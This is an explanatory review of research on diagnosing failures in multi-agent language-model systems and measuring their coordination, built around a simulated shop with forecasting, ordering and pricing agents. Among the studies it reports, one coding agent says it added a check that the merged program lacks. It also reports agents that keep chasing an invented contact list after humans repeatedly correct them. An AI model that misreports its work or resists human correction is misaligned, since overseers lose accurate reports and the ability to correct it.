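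Causal-graph methods first identify which steps relied on which. In the shop, the graph would have arrows from the forecast to the order and the price, and from the order and the price to the loss. A tool can then search backwards from the loss, which should keep it from attributing the failure to a late step that only repeated an earlier mistake.

CHIEF builds a dependency graph through several rounds of prompting. In the same tests with GPT-4o, it found the step that caused the failure in 26% of short logs and 15% of long ones, compared with 21% and 14% for the simple step-by-step prompt. ErrorProbe also maps dependencies, but adds separate model roles for investigating suspected causes and deciding between them. It reached 39% and 22%, so mapping dependencies probably isn't what helps most.

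#### Checking for particular kinds of mistake

AgentScope, a tool by Bi and colleagues, gives a model narrower questions. It first turns the trace into a graph that records each step's purpose, its action and the steps it depends on. A model then checks separately for each of ten types of failure, such as a tool call that doesn't fit the purpose stated in the previous step. Finally, AgentScope picks the violation that best explains the bad outcome.

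To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues made AgentErrata, a set of 303 failed runs. They took successful runs, inserted an error by replaying or editing them, and checked the results by hand. The position of each error is therefore known, and the original success is some evidence that the run would have succeeded without the error. AgentScope found the exact step in 28% to 31% of these runs with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and in 33% to 35% with DeepSeek-V3.2. With the two GPT models, the whole-log and step-by-step prompts scored between 1% and 11%.

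AgentScope had an advantage in this test because the inserted errors belong to the same ten types that it checks for. On Who&When, which Bi and colleagues didn't build, AgentScope with GPT-4o still did better than the simple prompts, but with GPT-5.1 it was no better than the step-by-step prompt.

The paper also reports that AgentScope located up to 77.8% of the errors in the short logs, but this counts any answer within three steps of the right one as correct. In a ten-step log, always answering "step 5" would be counted as correct for seven of the ten possible error positions.

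#### Reading a model's internal numbers

Two papers from October 2026 look for the decisive step in the numbers a language model computes while it reads a log. Zheng and colleagues ran seven small open models on Who&When and saved the internal numbers at the end of each step. For each model they trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that turns those numbers into a score:

$$s(x) = w^\top \hat{x} + b$$

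Here $\hat{x}$ is the rescaled list of internal numbers, and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that steps labelled decisive score highest. On new logs, the probe picks the step with the highest score. For Qwen 7B, the probe picked the right step in 48% of short logs, while the best of three prompts did so in 14%.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models contain information about the decisive step that doesn't appear in their answers. To get this information into the answers, they located the parts of each model that attended most to the decisive step and passed a signal from them to the parts that most affected the written answer. With this change, called grafting, Qwen 7B's written answers were right on 30% of short logs.

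But a probe can learn any regularity in the labels. In the short logs, the decisive step comes fourth on average, so a probe might partly detect how early a step is. A useful control would be a probe that receives only the step number and the agent's name.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues wanted a method that learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the decisive step. Their tool, SOAP, also uses an open model's internal numbers, averaged over each step to give a vector $v_t$. From the vectors of other failed runs, it works out the main directions in which steps vary. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so these directions mostly describe ordinary behaviour. A step gets a high score if it has little in common with a selected group of directions:

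$$S(s_t) = \frac{1}{q(v_t) + \epsilon}$$

where $q$ is the average squared size of $v_t$ along those directions and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake. An early click on the wrong link may be followed by twenty failed attempts to recover. SOAP therefore passes some of the later steps' scores back to the steps they drew on:

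$$\tilde{S}(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma B_i$$

$B_i$ is the average score of the later steps that drew on step $i$, weighted by how strongly the model attended to step $i$ when reading them. $\gamma$ sets how much of $B_i$ to add. Adding $B_i$ raised accuracy from 39% to 48% on the short logs. On the long logs, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 34.5%, which is one more correct answer over three test rounds of 29 runs each.

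SOAP still needs some step labels to choose its settings, from about 25 short runs or 12 long ones. These settings matter a great deal. On the short logs, the selected directions gave 39% before any passing back, while the strongest directions gave 13%.

The results on Who&When can be set side by side, although the tests used different parts of the collection and gaps of a few points mean little:

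| Method | Step, short logs | Step, long logs | Use of step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small models, best prompt for each | 11–24% | 4–18% | None |
| The same models with grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% | To choose which parts to connect |
| The same models with a probe | 37–48% | 18–29% | To train the probe |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34% | To choose settings |
| Five commercial models, prompted | 43–52% | 25–39% | None, unless seen in training |

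A company that can't send its traces to an outside provider could run a probe or SOAP on its own machines. But it would need some labelled failures from its own system, and even then the tool would probably miss the exact step in at least half of the runs.

### When experts blame different steps

Some of the answers counted as misses may be correct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that a failure can have several valid causes, so an answer key with only one step marks reasonable answers wrong. In the paper's example, one analyst blames an agent for not searching the web first, while another accepts starting with code and blames a later step. If two steps are equally good answers and the key contains only one, even a perfect method would match the key only half the time.

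For a fairer test, the researchers collected 289 runs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. Three experts independently examined every step and could mark as many as they liked. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. When one expert marked a step, each of the others also marked it a little less than half the time.

The researchers then ran each model three times per log and ranked the steps by how often it blamed them. They scored how closely this ranking matched the experts', with 1 being a perfect match. The score gives most credit for matching the top of the experts' list. On the long logs, the six models scored 0.29 to 0.44, while a random ranking scored 0.13. On the short logs, the models scored 0.39 to 0.79, while a random ranking scored 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that the poor results on Who&When come from its single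 answer key, not from a lack of ability in the models.

Their main experiments don't establish this, because they changed the models, the logs and the scoring at once. A direct test would score the same answers against one expert's choice and then against all three experts' choices.

Some evidence from other papers supports them. With the whole-log prompt, GPT-5.1 found the single labelled step in 3.5% of the long Who&When logs that Bi and colleagues gave it, no better than chance. The same model and type of prompt scored 0.37 on the new Magentic-One logs, well above a random ranking. Partial credit must account for part of that gain, but the answer key probably contributes too.

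The single answer key can explain at most part of the low scores. When Bi and colleagues switched GPT-5.1 to the step-by-step prompt, its accuracy on the long logs rose to between 21% and 24% against the same single key. The commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tested did better still. Using one answer key probably understates how well models do, but the 2025 models and prompts also seem to have been weak.

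Disagreement between experts doesn't prove that a failure had several causes either. A step that only one expert marked could be a valid alternative, a minor flaw or a slip. The experts wrote down what the agent should have done at each step they marked, so someone could replay the runs with those actions. If correcting either of two steps alone makes a run succeed, both were causes of its failure.

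People who agree on the facts can also choose different steps because they have different purposes. If a misread chart leads to a bad order, one assessor might look for where the error began and another for the last point when someone could have stopped it. Bi and colleagues found that in many of its apparent misses with GPT-5.1, AgentScope had chosen a later step in the same chain of events. Who&When's labels usually mark the start of the chain, while AgentScope searches for the error with the greatest effect on the outcome.

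### Two failures without a single culprit

In the shop, the definition gives an arbitrary answer. Cancelling either the extra order or the price rise would have prevented the loss, so both decisions qualify. The "earliest" rule assigns the failure to the ordering agent because it placed its order at 09:00:27, eight seconds before the pricing agent raised the price. If the pricing agent had made the same decision ten seconds sooner, the rule would have assigned the failure to that agent instead.

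One could even blame the pricing agent, because it acted later and a lookup could have revealed the order. When the ordering agent acted, the price had not yet risen.

One could also say that no agent made a mistake, since both decisions were reasonable given what each agent knew. The definition considers only mistakes, so there would be nothing to correct and no decisive step. This problem is likely to recur with coordination failures, which can happen even when every agent's own step looks reasonable.

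Now change the example so that two agents make the same error independently. The forecasting agent and the ordering agent both read the chart themselves, and both read 10.5K as 105K. The software orders whichever figure is higher, to avoid running out of stock:

| Forecasting agent reads | Ordering agent reads | Software orders for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105K | 105K | 105K | Failure |
| 10.5K | 105K | 105K | Failure |
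| 105K | 10.5K | 105K | Failure |
| 10.5K | 10.5K | 10.5K | Success |

Correcting either agent alone doesn't change the outcome, so $\Delta$ is zero for both and the formula identifies no step, even though the two misreadings clearly caused the failure. The literal version of the definition also corrects all later mistakes, so it would attribute the failure to the forecasting agent only because that agent read the chart first.

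This could easily happen if both agents run on the same model and miss the same errors. To find such a failure, an assessor has to correct two or more steps at once. A run of 50 steps has 1,225 pairs of steps, so it makes sense to start with steps where different agents handled the same information.

More human labels wouldn't resolve either case. In the shop example, the experts could understand everything that happened and still have no reason to choose one step over another. In the misread chart example, the right answer is a pair of steps, but the answer format allows only one.

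### Replaying a run with one step changed

Restarting a run from a suspect step with a corrected action directly tests whether the correction would have prevented the failure. But because agents can behave differently from run to run, the result of a single replay can be misleading.

Let $p_0$ be the chance of success when the agents restart from that point without any correction, and $p_1$ the chance with the correction. The effect of the correction is

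$$p_1 - p_0$$

Suppose restarting a failed run without changes succeeds 40% of the time. A correction that has no effect will then also have a 40% chance of appearing to fix the run. If an assessor tries one such correction at each of 30 steps, about 12 will seem to fix it.

The problem is worse if an assessor replays each step once and blames the earliest step whose replay succeeds. In the same example, at least one of the first three steps would appear decisive 78% of the time, so the assessor would usually blame a step near the start of the run, whatever had caused the failure.

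Repeating the replays solves the problem but takes many runs. If a correction raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, an assessor needs about 42 replays with it and 42 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing 30 steps this way would take 2,520 replays. An assessor can reduce that number by using one of the attribution tools to pick three or four suspect steps and testing only those.

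Replay results also depend on what the writer of the correction knows. In the shop, "Order no extra consoles" is the right action only for someone who knows the price is about to rise. A fairer test uses a correction the ordering agent could have thought of, such as asking about the price before buying.

Another approach, which needs no corrections, is to restart the original run several times after each step and record how often it succeeds. If the success rate is 60% after step 6 and 15% after step 7, step 7 caused most of the loss in success rate, whether or not it looks like a mistake.

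In the shop, if the ordering agent always buys heavily after such a forecast and the pricing agent always raises the price, the success rate is zero before either acts, so no later step can lower it. The failure was already built into the system, and the assessor should look at how the developers connected the agents.

### Sharing out responsibility

If several agents contributed to a failure, an assessor can give each one a share of the responsibility. An agent's share can measure different things, such as how many people or other agents suspect it or how much its action changed the result.

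*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has the agents that did the task vote on which components caused the failure. A model first lists every component that could have caused it, including equipment, people and communication channels. Each agent then reviews its own part in the run and votes privately for any number of components. POIROT identifies components, but not steps.

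A vote counts for more if it is close to accusing only the agent that cast it, on the theory that agents have the best information about their own work. With $N$ components, the weight of agent $i$'s vote is

$$w_i = 0.25 + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{N}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of components on which its vote differs from a vote for itself alone. Each component's score is the total weight of the votes against it.

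Suppose the shop's list contains only the three agents. The forecasting agent accuses the pricing agent, the ordering agent accuses itself and the pricing agent, and the pricing agent accuses the ordering agent:

| Voter | Accused | $d_i$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Pricing | 2 | 0.42 |
| Ordering | Ordering and pricing | 1 | 0.58 |
| Pricing | Ordering | 2 | 0.42 |

The ordering and pricing agents both score 1 and the forecasting agent scores 0, which seems about right. But POIROT can't identify the agents at fault unless it is given how many there are. In the experiments, that number came from the answer key. Someone assessing a real failure wouldn't have it, and a tool designed to identify only one agent would have to choose arbitrarily between the two that tied.

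Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the method with three models on three sets of runs: short Who&When logs, a simulated rehabilitation clinic and a simulated trading firm. When the agents reviewed themselves and voted privately, they did better than a single model reading the whole log in all nine combinations of model and run set, by up to 50 percentage points. Letting them read one another's reviews before voting made the results worse, because they tended to settle on the same wrong culprit. Questioning one another afterwards didn't make up for this. These results favor collecting each agent's explanation of a failure separately.

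Votes measure suspicion, and agents that share a blind spot may all suspect the wrong component. To measure effect, an assessor can use the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. For the shop, start with neither the extra order nor the price rise and add them one at a time:

| Sequence | Effect of the extra order | Effect of the price rise |
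|---|---|---|
| Order first, then price | +$3,000 | −$5,000 |
| Price first, then order | −$27,000 | +$25,000 |
| Average | −$12,000 | +$10,000 |

The averages add up to −$2,000, the difference between the $1,000 profit with neither decision and the $1,000 loss with both. By this measure, the extra order reduced profit and the price rise increased it.

The answer changes if the assessor counts only whether the shop lost money. The two decisions cause a loss only in combination, so each gets half the responsibility. The two agents that misread the chart also get half each, although preventing that failure requires correcting both agents and preventing the shop's loss requires correcting only one decision. Equal shares therefore don't show how many corrections are necessary, so a report that includes them should also state which corrections, alone or together, would have prevented the failure.

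The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of decisions. Three decisions have eight combinations and twenty have about a million, and each combination may need dozens of replays. In a large system, an assessor would have to test a random sample of sequences.

Even a precise division of blame may not identify the best repair. In the shop, letting the pricing agent look up pending deliveries would probably help most. The assessor can test this by restarting the run at 09:00:13 many times, with and without the lookup, and comparing how often the shop loses money. If losses continue mainly in runs where the pricing agent finishes first, the agent is looking for orders that don't exist yet, and the developers will need to make it wait.

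## Measuring coordination separately from individual skill

A system's success rate depends on how well its agents work together, but also on how good each agent is at its own job, how hard the tasks are and how much computing the system uses. If the retailer lets its pricing agent look up pending deliveries and the shop then loses money less often, the agents may be coordinating better, but a switch to a stronger model or fewer surges in demand that month could also explain the improvement.

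A team of agents can succeed without teamwork. *TeamBench* (2026), a set of tests with separate planning, working and checking agents, was built around this problem. It points out that one dominant agent can do everyone's job if developers assign roles only through instructions. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem by reporting a separate score for coordination, worth 159 of the 376 points. A group could earn 58% of the total without any of those points.

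### Comparing teams at equal cost

*Coordination gain* is the team's success rate minus that of the best single-agent setup at equal cost:

$$G = S_{\text{team}} - \max_{\pi} S_{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all the ways of using a single agent that cost no more than the team. These invented figures show why the cost matters:

| Setup | Cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 1 | 60% |
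| Team | 5 | 62% |
| One agent, five attempts and a reliable checker | 5 | 75% |

The team's success rate is 2 percentage points higher than that of a single attempt, but its coordination gain is −13 points, so a company that bought the team for its higher success rate could have gotten better results by spending the same money on retries.

If the five attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Something like 75% is more realistic, because an agent that misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it again. The checker also has to recognise a correct result. A checker for code might be a set of tests, but the shop can't check an order before customers have bought the consoles. Without a checker, researchers often let the agent answer several times and take the most common answer. If there is a checker, the team should be able to use it too, or the comparison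 will mostly measure the value of the checker.

"Equal cost" can refer to several resources. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six: reasoning tokens, all tokens, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. Assessors can rarely match all six, so *PACE* proposes a rule for each resource they choose to compare. They can claim that a team does better only if the single agent had at least as much of that resource as the team. They can rule out a gain if a single agent did equally well with no more of the resource than the team had.

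Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to nine published studies. One of them compared debates among five agents with simpler methods, across 14 combinations of model and test. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debates 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote on the five agents' first answers, given before they read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time. The debates used more computation than the vote and were about 3 points less accurate.

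In 123 comparisons, a team of agents beat a single agent that answered once. When the single agent could answer several times, the team no longer led in 53 of them. Most of those 53 leads had been small enough to be noise. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the benefits of teams, so these figures don't show how often teams help in general.

### Controlled comparisons

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest controlled comparisons of single agents and teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and task instructions. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and software joined their outputs. In a centralised team, one agent directed the others,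 and in a decentralised team the agents debated. A hybrid team had a director and some direct exchanges between the other agents. The revised paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), covers 260 combinations of model, setup and test.

These are the average success rates for a single agent and for whichever kind of team did best on each test:

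| Test | Single agent | Best team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +28.2 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +3.5 |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +2.9 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +0.6 |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −1.1 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −22.2 |

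Picking the best of four teams after seeing the results somewhat overstates team performance, but the differences are consistent with what the agents had to do. In the financial tasks, agents could research regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, one agent looked up a recipe, another checked the inventory and a third crafted the object, although a single agent could do all this in three short turns.

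Kim and colleagues say they matched the computing budgets, but their results make this doubtful. The teams took between 58% and 515% more turns than the single agent. The single agent and the centralised team had almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), yet the paper reports three times as many successes per token for the single agent. If both had used the same number of tokens, their successes per token would be nearly equal. The researchers matched the maximum number of steps, so the single agent may have stopped earlier.

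By the rule above, the teams' losses in Minecraft still stand, because they occurred despite the extra computing. The 28-point gain in financial analysis is less clearly due to coordination. That is a lot for a single agent to make up, but finding out whether it could would require giving it the extra tokens.

The paper also concludes that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. That rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and test for software repair and command-line work, though each had only 20 tasks. The office tasks in the table are an exception. The evidence for the rule in the paper's statistical model also weakens once the analysis accounts for similarities between results on the same test. The unsurprising finding that tasks on which one agent does well are also easier for teams remains well supported. I would treat 45% as a prompt to test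 a single agent first rather than as a threshold.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. Each agent added a different feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two could send each other messages. Software then merged their changes and tested both features. For comparison, one agent added both features alone.

With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as the single agent. They did worse even though each agent could take up to 100 actions, which allowed a pair twice as many as the single agent. But the single agent could see all of its own changes, while the members of a pair couldn't see each other's, so pairs that share a workspace might do better.

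*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams equal budgets of reasoning tokens on questions that require several pieces of evidence. It found that single agents from three model families matched or beat teams. "Matched" seems more accurate, because in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's analysis of the study's 96 comparisons, the average difference was 0.7 points and teams were ahead in 32.

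### How much of a gain is noise?

Scores can differ by a few points even when coordination has not changed. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) built three versions of a customer-service system on Claude Haiku 4.5. Two versions could use a shared record of failed attempts, each in a different way, and the third could not. The record was empty on the first attempt at each task, so all three versions should have performed alike on that attempt.

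Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran 100 tasks twice. The differences between versions on first attempts ranged from −3 to +18 points. The 18-point difference looked statistically significant in the first round but became −3 in the second. They say the gains reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents are smaller than the noise they measured. Those gains may still be real, because noise depends on the model, the test and the number of tasks, but this is a good reason to repeat a comparison before believing it.

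They also recommend counting only the runs in which the coordination mechanism had something to act on. For the shop, that means comparing only months when a delivery was pending, since otherwise the lookup has nothing to find. This makes the sample smaller. Their own test was left with between 8 and 17 pairs of runs that could show a difference, too few to detect a medium-sized effect.

### Taking the messages away

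Coordination gain shows whether a team is worth the tokens it uses, but not whether its agents coordinated. A team might win because one agent has better instructions, or lose because it uses too many tokens even though its agents coordinate well. A more direct test is to run the same team with and without communication.

In experiments by Khatua and colleagues, messages between agents reduced the number of conflicting edits but made no significant difference to success. An assessor who counted only conflicting edits would have seen an improvement. In one failed run, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

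Messages may also make no difference because the agents don't need them. Psychologists avoid this problem with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which all members of a group get the same facts favouring a wrong answer, and each also gets private facts that point to the right one when combined. *Consilience* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of such studies with people, in which groups spent more time on shared facts than on private ones and found the answer less often than groups whose members had all the facts. HiddenBench, from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), contains 65 such tasks for language models.

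Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The agents had to choose among four candidates. One version replaced every message with text from a different task, as a placebo:

| Setup | Correct |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Five agents with split facts, irrelevant messages | 24.8% |
| Five agents with split facts, real messages | 18.2% |
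| Vote of five answers from split facts, no messages | 7.7% |
| Vote of 30 answers from split facts, no messages | 1.0% |

The debate with real messages scored 17 points higher than the 30 answers, which cost nearly as much, but the debate with irrelevant messages scored even higher. The gain therefore probably didn't come from the agents sharing their facts. More likely, any extra text distracted them from the wrong answer, which moved them closer to random guessing.

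The placebo didn't match the real debate exactly, since it used 48% more tokens. The candidates' names were also the same in every task, and the result comes from one weak model. Still, the debate would have looked like a success without the placebo, and only the single-agent run showed that the same model could solve almost every task.

### Scoring plans and messages

These comparisons need many runs. An assessor may prefer to measure coordination from the traces of just a few runs, which requires deciding what counts as coordination. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests how groups of agents plan physical tasks, found that doing well on one aspect of coordination doesn't necessarily carry over to others, so no single measure is likely to be enough.

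*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du et al., 2025) measures progress by *milestones*, the intermediate steps a team completes, and also scores the quality of coordination by having an LLM judge read and rate the agents' plans. The judge can make mistakes, and even when it rates a plan correctly, the agents may not follow it. In one *CooperBench* run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program did not contain the check. A judge that read only the plan could reasonably have given that plan full marks.

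Milestones are harder to fake, but one agent may complete them all. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review that summarises *MultiAgentBench*, reports that adding a planning step improved milestone completion by 3%. Distinguishing an effect that small from noise would take many runs.

Counting messages is cheaper. Kim and colleagues divided the number of messages between agents by the number of reasoning turns, and fitted a curve in which success rises with this density $c$ and then levels off:

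$$S = 0.73 + 0.28\ln(c)$$

The curve predicts a 33% success rate for the hybrid teams, at 0.24 messages per turn, but they achieved 45%. Message density had no significant effect in the paper's larger statistical model either. Khatua and colleagues found that agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, often repeating themselves or leaving questions unanswered.

Counting messages that express agreement can mislead, because agents can agree on a wrong answer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates on a set of exam questions, all five agents ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts. The debates would have scored higher on agreement partly because they produced more unanimous mistakes.

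### Agents that abandon correct answers

In a typical conformity test, an agent answers a question, sees the answers of other agents, and answers again. The score is the share of its initially correct answers that it gives up. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents gave up correct answers most often when no other agent agreed with them, which looks like social pressure.

But agents also change their answers for other reasons. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) asked agents to reconsider without showing them anything from their peers. On the exam questions in MMLU-Pro, 37% of answers changed anyway. When agents saw their peers' answers, 47% changed. Only 39% of those changes fitted a strict definition of conformity, in which an agent keeps its answer when it reconsiders alone but switches to a peer's answer when it sees one. Without testing agents alone as well, researchers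 would attribute to peer influence many changes that would have happened anyway.

An agent that never changes its mind would get a perfect score, even though nobody could correct it. The assessor also needs the rate at which wrong agents become right. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combines the two rates in a simple model. If $p$ is the share of agents that are correct, $a$ the chance that a correct agent becomes wrong in one round, and $b$ the chance that a wrong agent becomes correct, accuracy changes by

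$$(1-p)b - pa$$

If discussion makes $a = 10\%$ of correct answers wrong and corrects $b = 30\%$ of wrong ones, a group that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84%. Accuracy falls whenever the group starts above $b/(a+b)$, or 75%. The same agents can therefore help each other on hard questions and mislead each other on easy ones. This threshold is only a rough guide because the calculation assumes that the rates don't depend on how many peers agree, which conflicts with the finding in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*.

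Conformity tests usually record whether an agent switches to its peers' answer, but not whether it later resists correction, which may do more damage. In the hidden-profile test, an agent that shared a wrong answer with all four of its peers abandoned it only 4.4% of the time in a real debate, compared with 63.0% when the messages were irrelevant. The agents in the AI Village likewise kept searching for a contact list they had invented after humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

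To test for resistance to correction, the assessor can compare an agent that adopted a wrong answer from its peers with one that reached the same wrong answer alone. The assessor then shows both agents the same evidence for the right answer. If the first agent changes its answer less often, its peers have made it harder to correct.

### Predicting what other agents will do

Reid and colleagues propose a prediction test for the shop. Its simplest score is the share of the agents' predictions that come true.

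Suppose the pricing agent changes the price of a console on 3 days out of 100. An ordering agent that always predicts "no change" is right 97% of the time but wrong on all 3 days when the price changes. The assessor should compare an ordering agent's score with the score from always predicting "no change", and report accuracy on days with price changes separately.

Even a correct prediction helps only if the agent uses it. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations. In these cases, one agent had clearly told its partner what it was doing, but the partner acted as if that work wasn't happening. This is the closest *CooperBench* comes to measuring prediction, but the agents never stated their predictions. If someone had asked the second agent what the first was doing, it might have answered correctly and still written incompatible code.

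Asking agents for predictions can also change the result. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) found that agents behaved differently as a group when told to think about what the others might do. If the shop's agents don't normally make predictions, asking for them creates a different system, so the assessor should check whether it loses money as often as the original.

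### Diversity of words and diversity of errors

Agents that all do the same work add little to one another. One way to detect this is to compare their texts. Software turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between two lists, $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Texts with similar content usually score close to 1. Kim and colleagues define a team's redundancy as the average of these scores. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the same figures as the share of subtasks that several agents performed. The average score doesn't measure that share, because two agents can perform the same subtask and write it up differently.

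"Order 300 more consoles" and "do not order 300 more consoles" are very similar texts with opposite consequences. Two reports that differ in style and length can still both contain the misread figure of 105K.

Another measure ignores the wording and looks at how widely the final answers are spread. The *entropy* of the answers is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents that gave answer $i$. If all five agents agree, entropy is zero. A split of three to two gives 0.97 bits, and five different answers give 2.32. High entropy can come from useful disagreement or from random guessing. Zero entropy can mean that all five agents are right or that they share a blind spot. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both made a mistake agreed about 60% of the time.

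A company needs agents that make different errors, and an assessor can measure this only on tasks with known answers. Even making different errors may not be enough. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with a Qwen model, the two were less likely to be right or wrong on the same questions, but a majority vote improved by only 0.3 points.

### Information that only the group has

Some researchers test for coordination by checking whether the agents' actions, taken together, predict something that no single agent's actions predict alone. This lets them detect coordination without deciding in advance what it should look like.

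Suppose two agents each choose left or right at random in every round. Whenever their choices match, they also match in the next round, and whenever they differ, they differ again:

| Agent A now | Agent B now | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Choices match |
| Left | Right | Choices differ |
| Right | Left | Choices differ |
| Right | Right | Choices match |

Someone who sees only one agent's choice has a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether the agents' next choices will match, but someone who sees both choices knows for certain. *Mutual information*, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Each agent's choice alone provides 0 bits about whether the next choices will match, and the two together provide 1 bit, which is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The extra information from seeing both choices together is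 called *synergy*.

One of Riedl's tests compares what the state of the whole group predicts with what its members predict separately:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is a measure of the group at time $t$, here whether the choices match, and $X_{k,t}$ is the action of agent $k$. In the example, $S = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. The score can miss coordination when agents duplicate one another. If both agents always chose the same side and never switched, and $V$ recorded that side, each agent's action alone would predict the next round, and the score would be $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$.

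Riedl tried to measure coordination separately from individual skill using a guessing game. Ten agents each name a number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group, and the only feedback is "too high" or "too low". If they all react in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target. To settle on it, some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

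Most groups ran on GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. The agents were given plain instructions, an invented personality, or a personality and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The agents exchanged no messages, so any coordination between them would also show why reading messages cannot rule out hidden coordination.

#### Controls

A positive score alone proves little, because short records make unrelated events look connected. If three agents chose left or right at random for ten rounds, their joint choices would seem to give about half a bit of information about an unrelated coin toss. Riedl therefore corrected for small samples and compared each score with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess, to test whether stable roles mattered. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another,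 which kept each agent's habits but broke any alignment between agents. Riedl also removed trends over time, since agents that all learn at once can appear to coordinate.

Only about 3.5% of the groups had a result that was significant on its own ($p < 0.05$), which is less than the 5% or so expected by chance if no group coordinated. The evidence for coordination comes from combining the groups, which gave a $p$-value below $10^{-16}$. Combining results can reveal a slight tendency in many groups, but it can also magnify a slight flaw in the shuffling. Riedl got similar results with other estimates and another test of synergy, which makes a flaw less likely. Even so, an assessor could not use this test to find out whether a particular group coordinates.

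Instructing agents to think about others made the group's next error more predictable from sets of three agents, but it didn't significantly change how often groups found the target. Synergy alone didn't predict success either. Groups did better when they had both synergy and *redundancy*, meaning information that several agents each carry ($p = 0.014$). Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need different roles as well as a shared goal. These results all come from one simple game, and Riedl does not claim that ten agents play it better than one.

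*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use tests like these before describing a team as more than the sum of its parts. This is reasonable, but synergy isn't always coordination. Suppose the shop's ordering agent places a large order in half of all months, and the pricing agent independently raises the price in half. The shop loses money only when both happen. Each decision alone provides 0.31 bits of information about whether the shop loses money, and the two together provide 0.81 bits. That is 0.19 bits more than the two separate amounts combined, although neither agent takes account of the other.

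The extra information comes from how the two decisions determine the profit. The assessor can discover this by shuffling the price decisions among the months, recalculating the profits and repeating the test. Shuffling would destroy any real coordination, but with enough months of data the score stays at about 0.19 bits.

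## Testing the whole system before deployment

Data from quiet months won't show how the retailer's agents respond to a surge, no matter how the retailer scores coordination. Before the agents can place real orders, someone has to deliberately put the whole running system through difficult situations.

### Four stages

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to more harm than the one before. They give no numerical thresholds for moving on. Their rule is that each stage should confirm what earlier ones found, and that any discrepancy needs an explanation before the system goes further. For the shop, the stages might look like this:

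| Stage | What the agents act on | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invented customers, suppliers and deliveries | Many repeated runs, including surges and late deliveries, with an explanation for every large loss |
| Sandbox | A copy of the shop's software and past data, cut off from real suppliers | Failures about as common as in the simulation, and injected errors that rarely reach an order |
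| Pilot | Real orders for one product, with a spending limit and a manager's approval | Few orders that the manager had to change, and no rise in losses as approvals become rarer |
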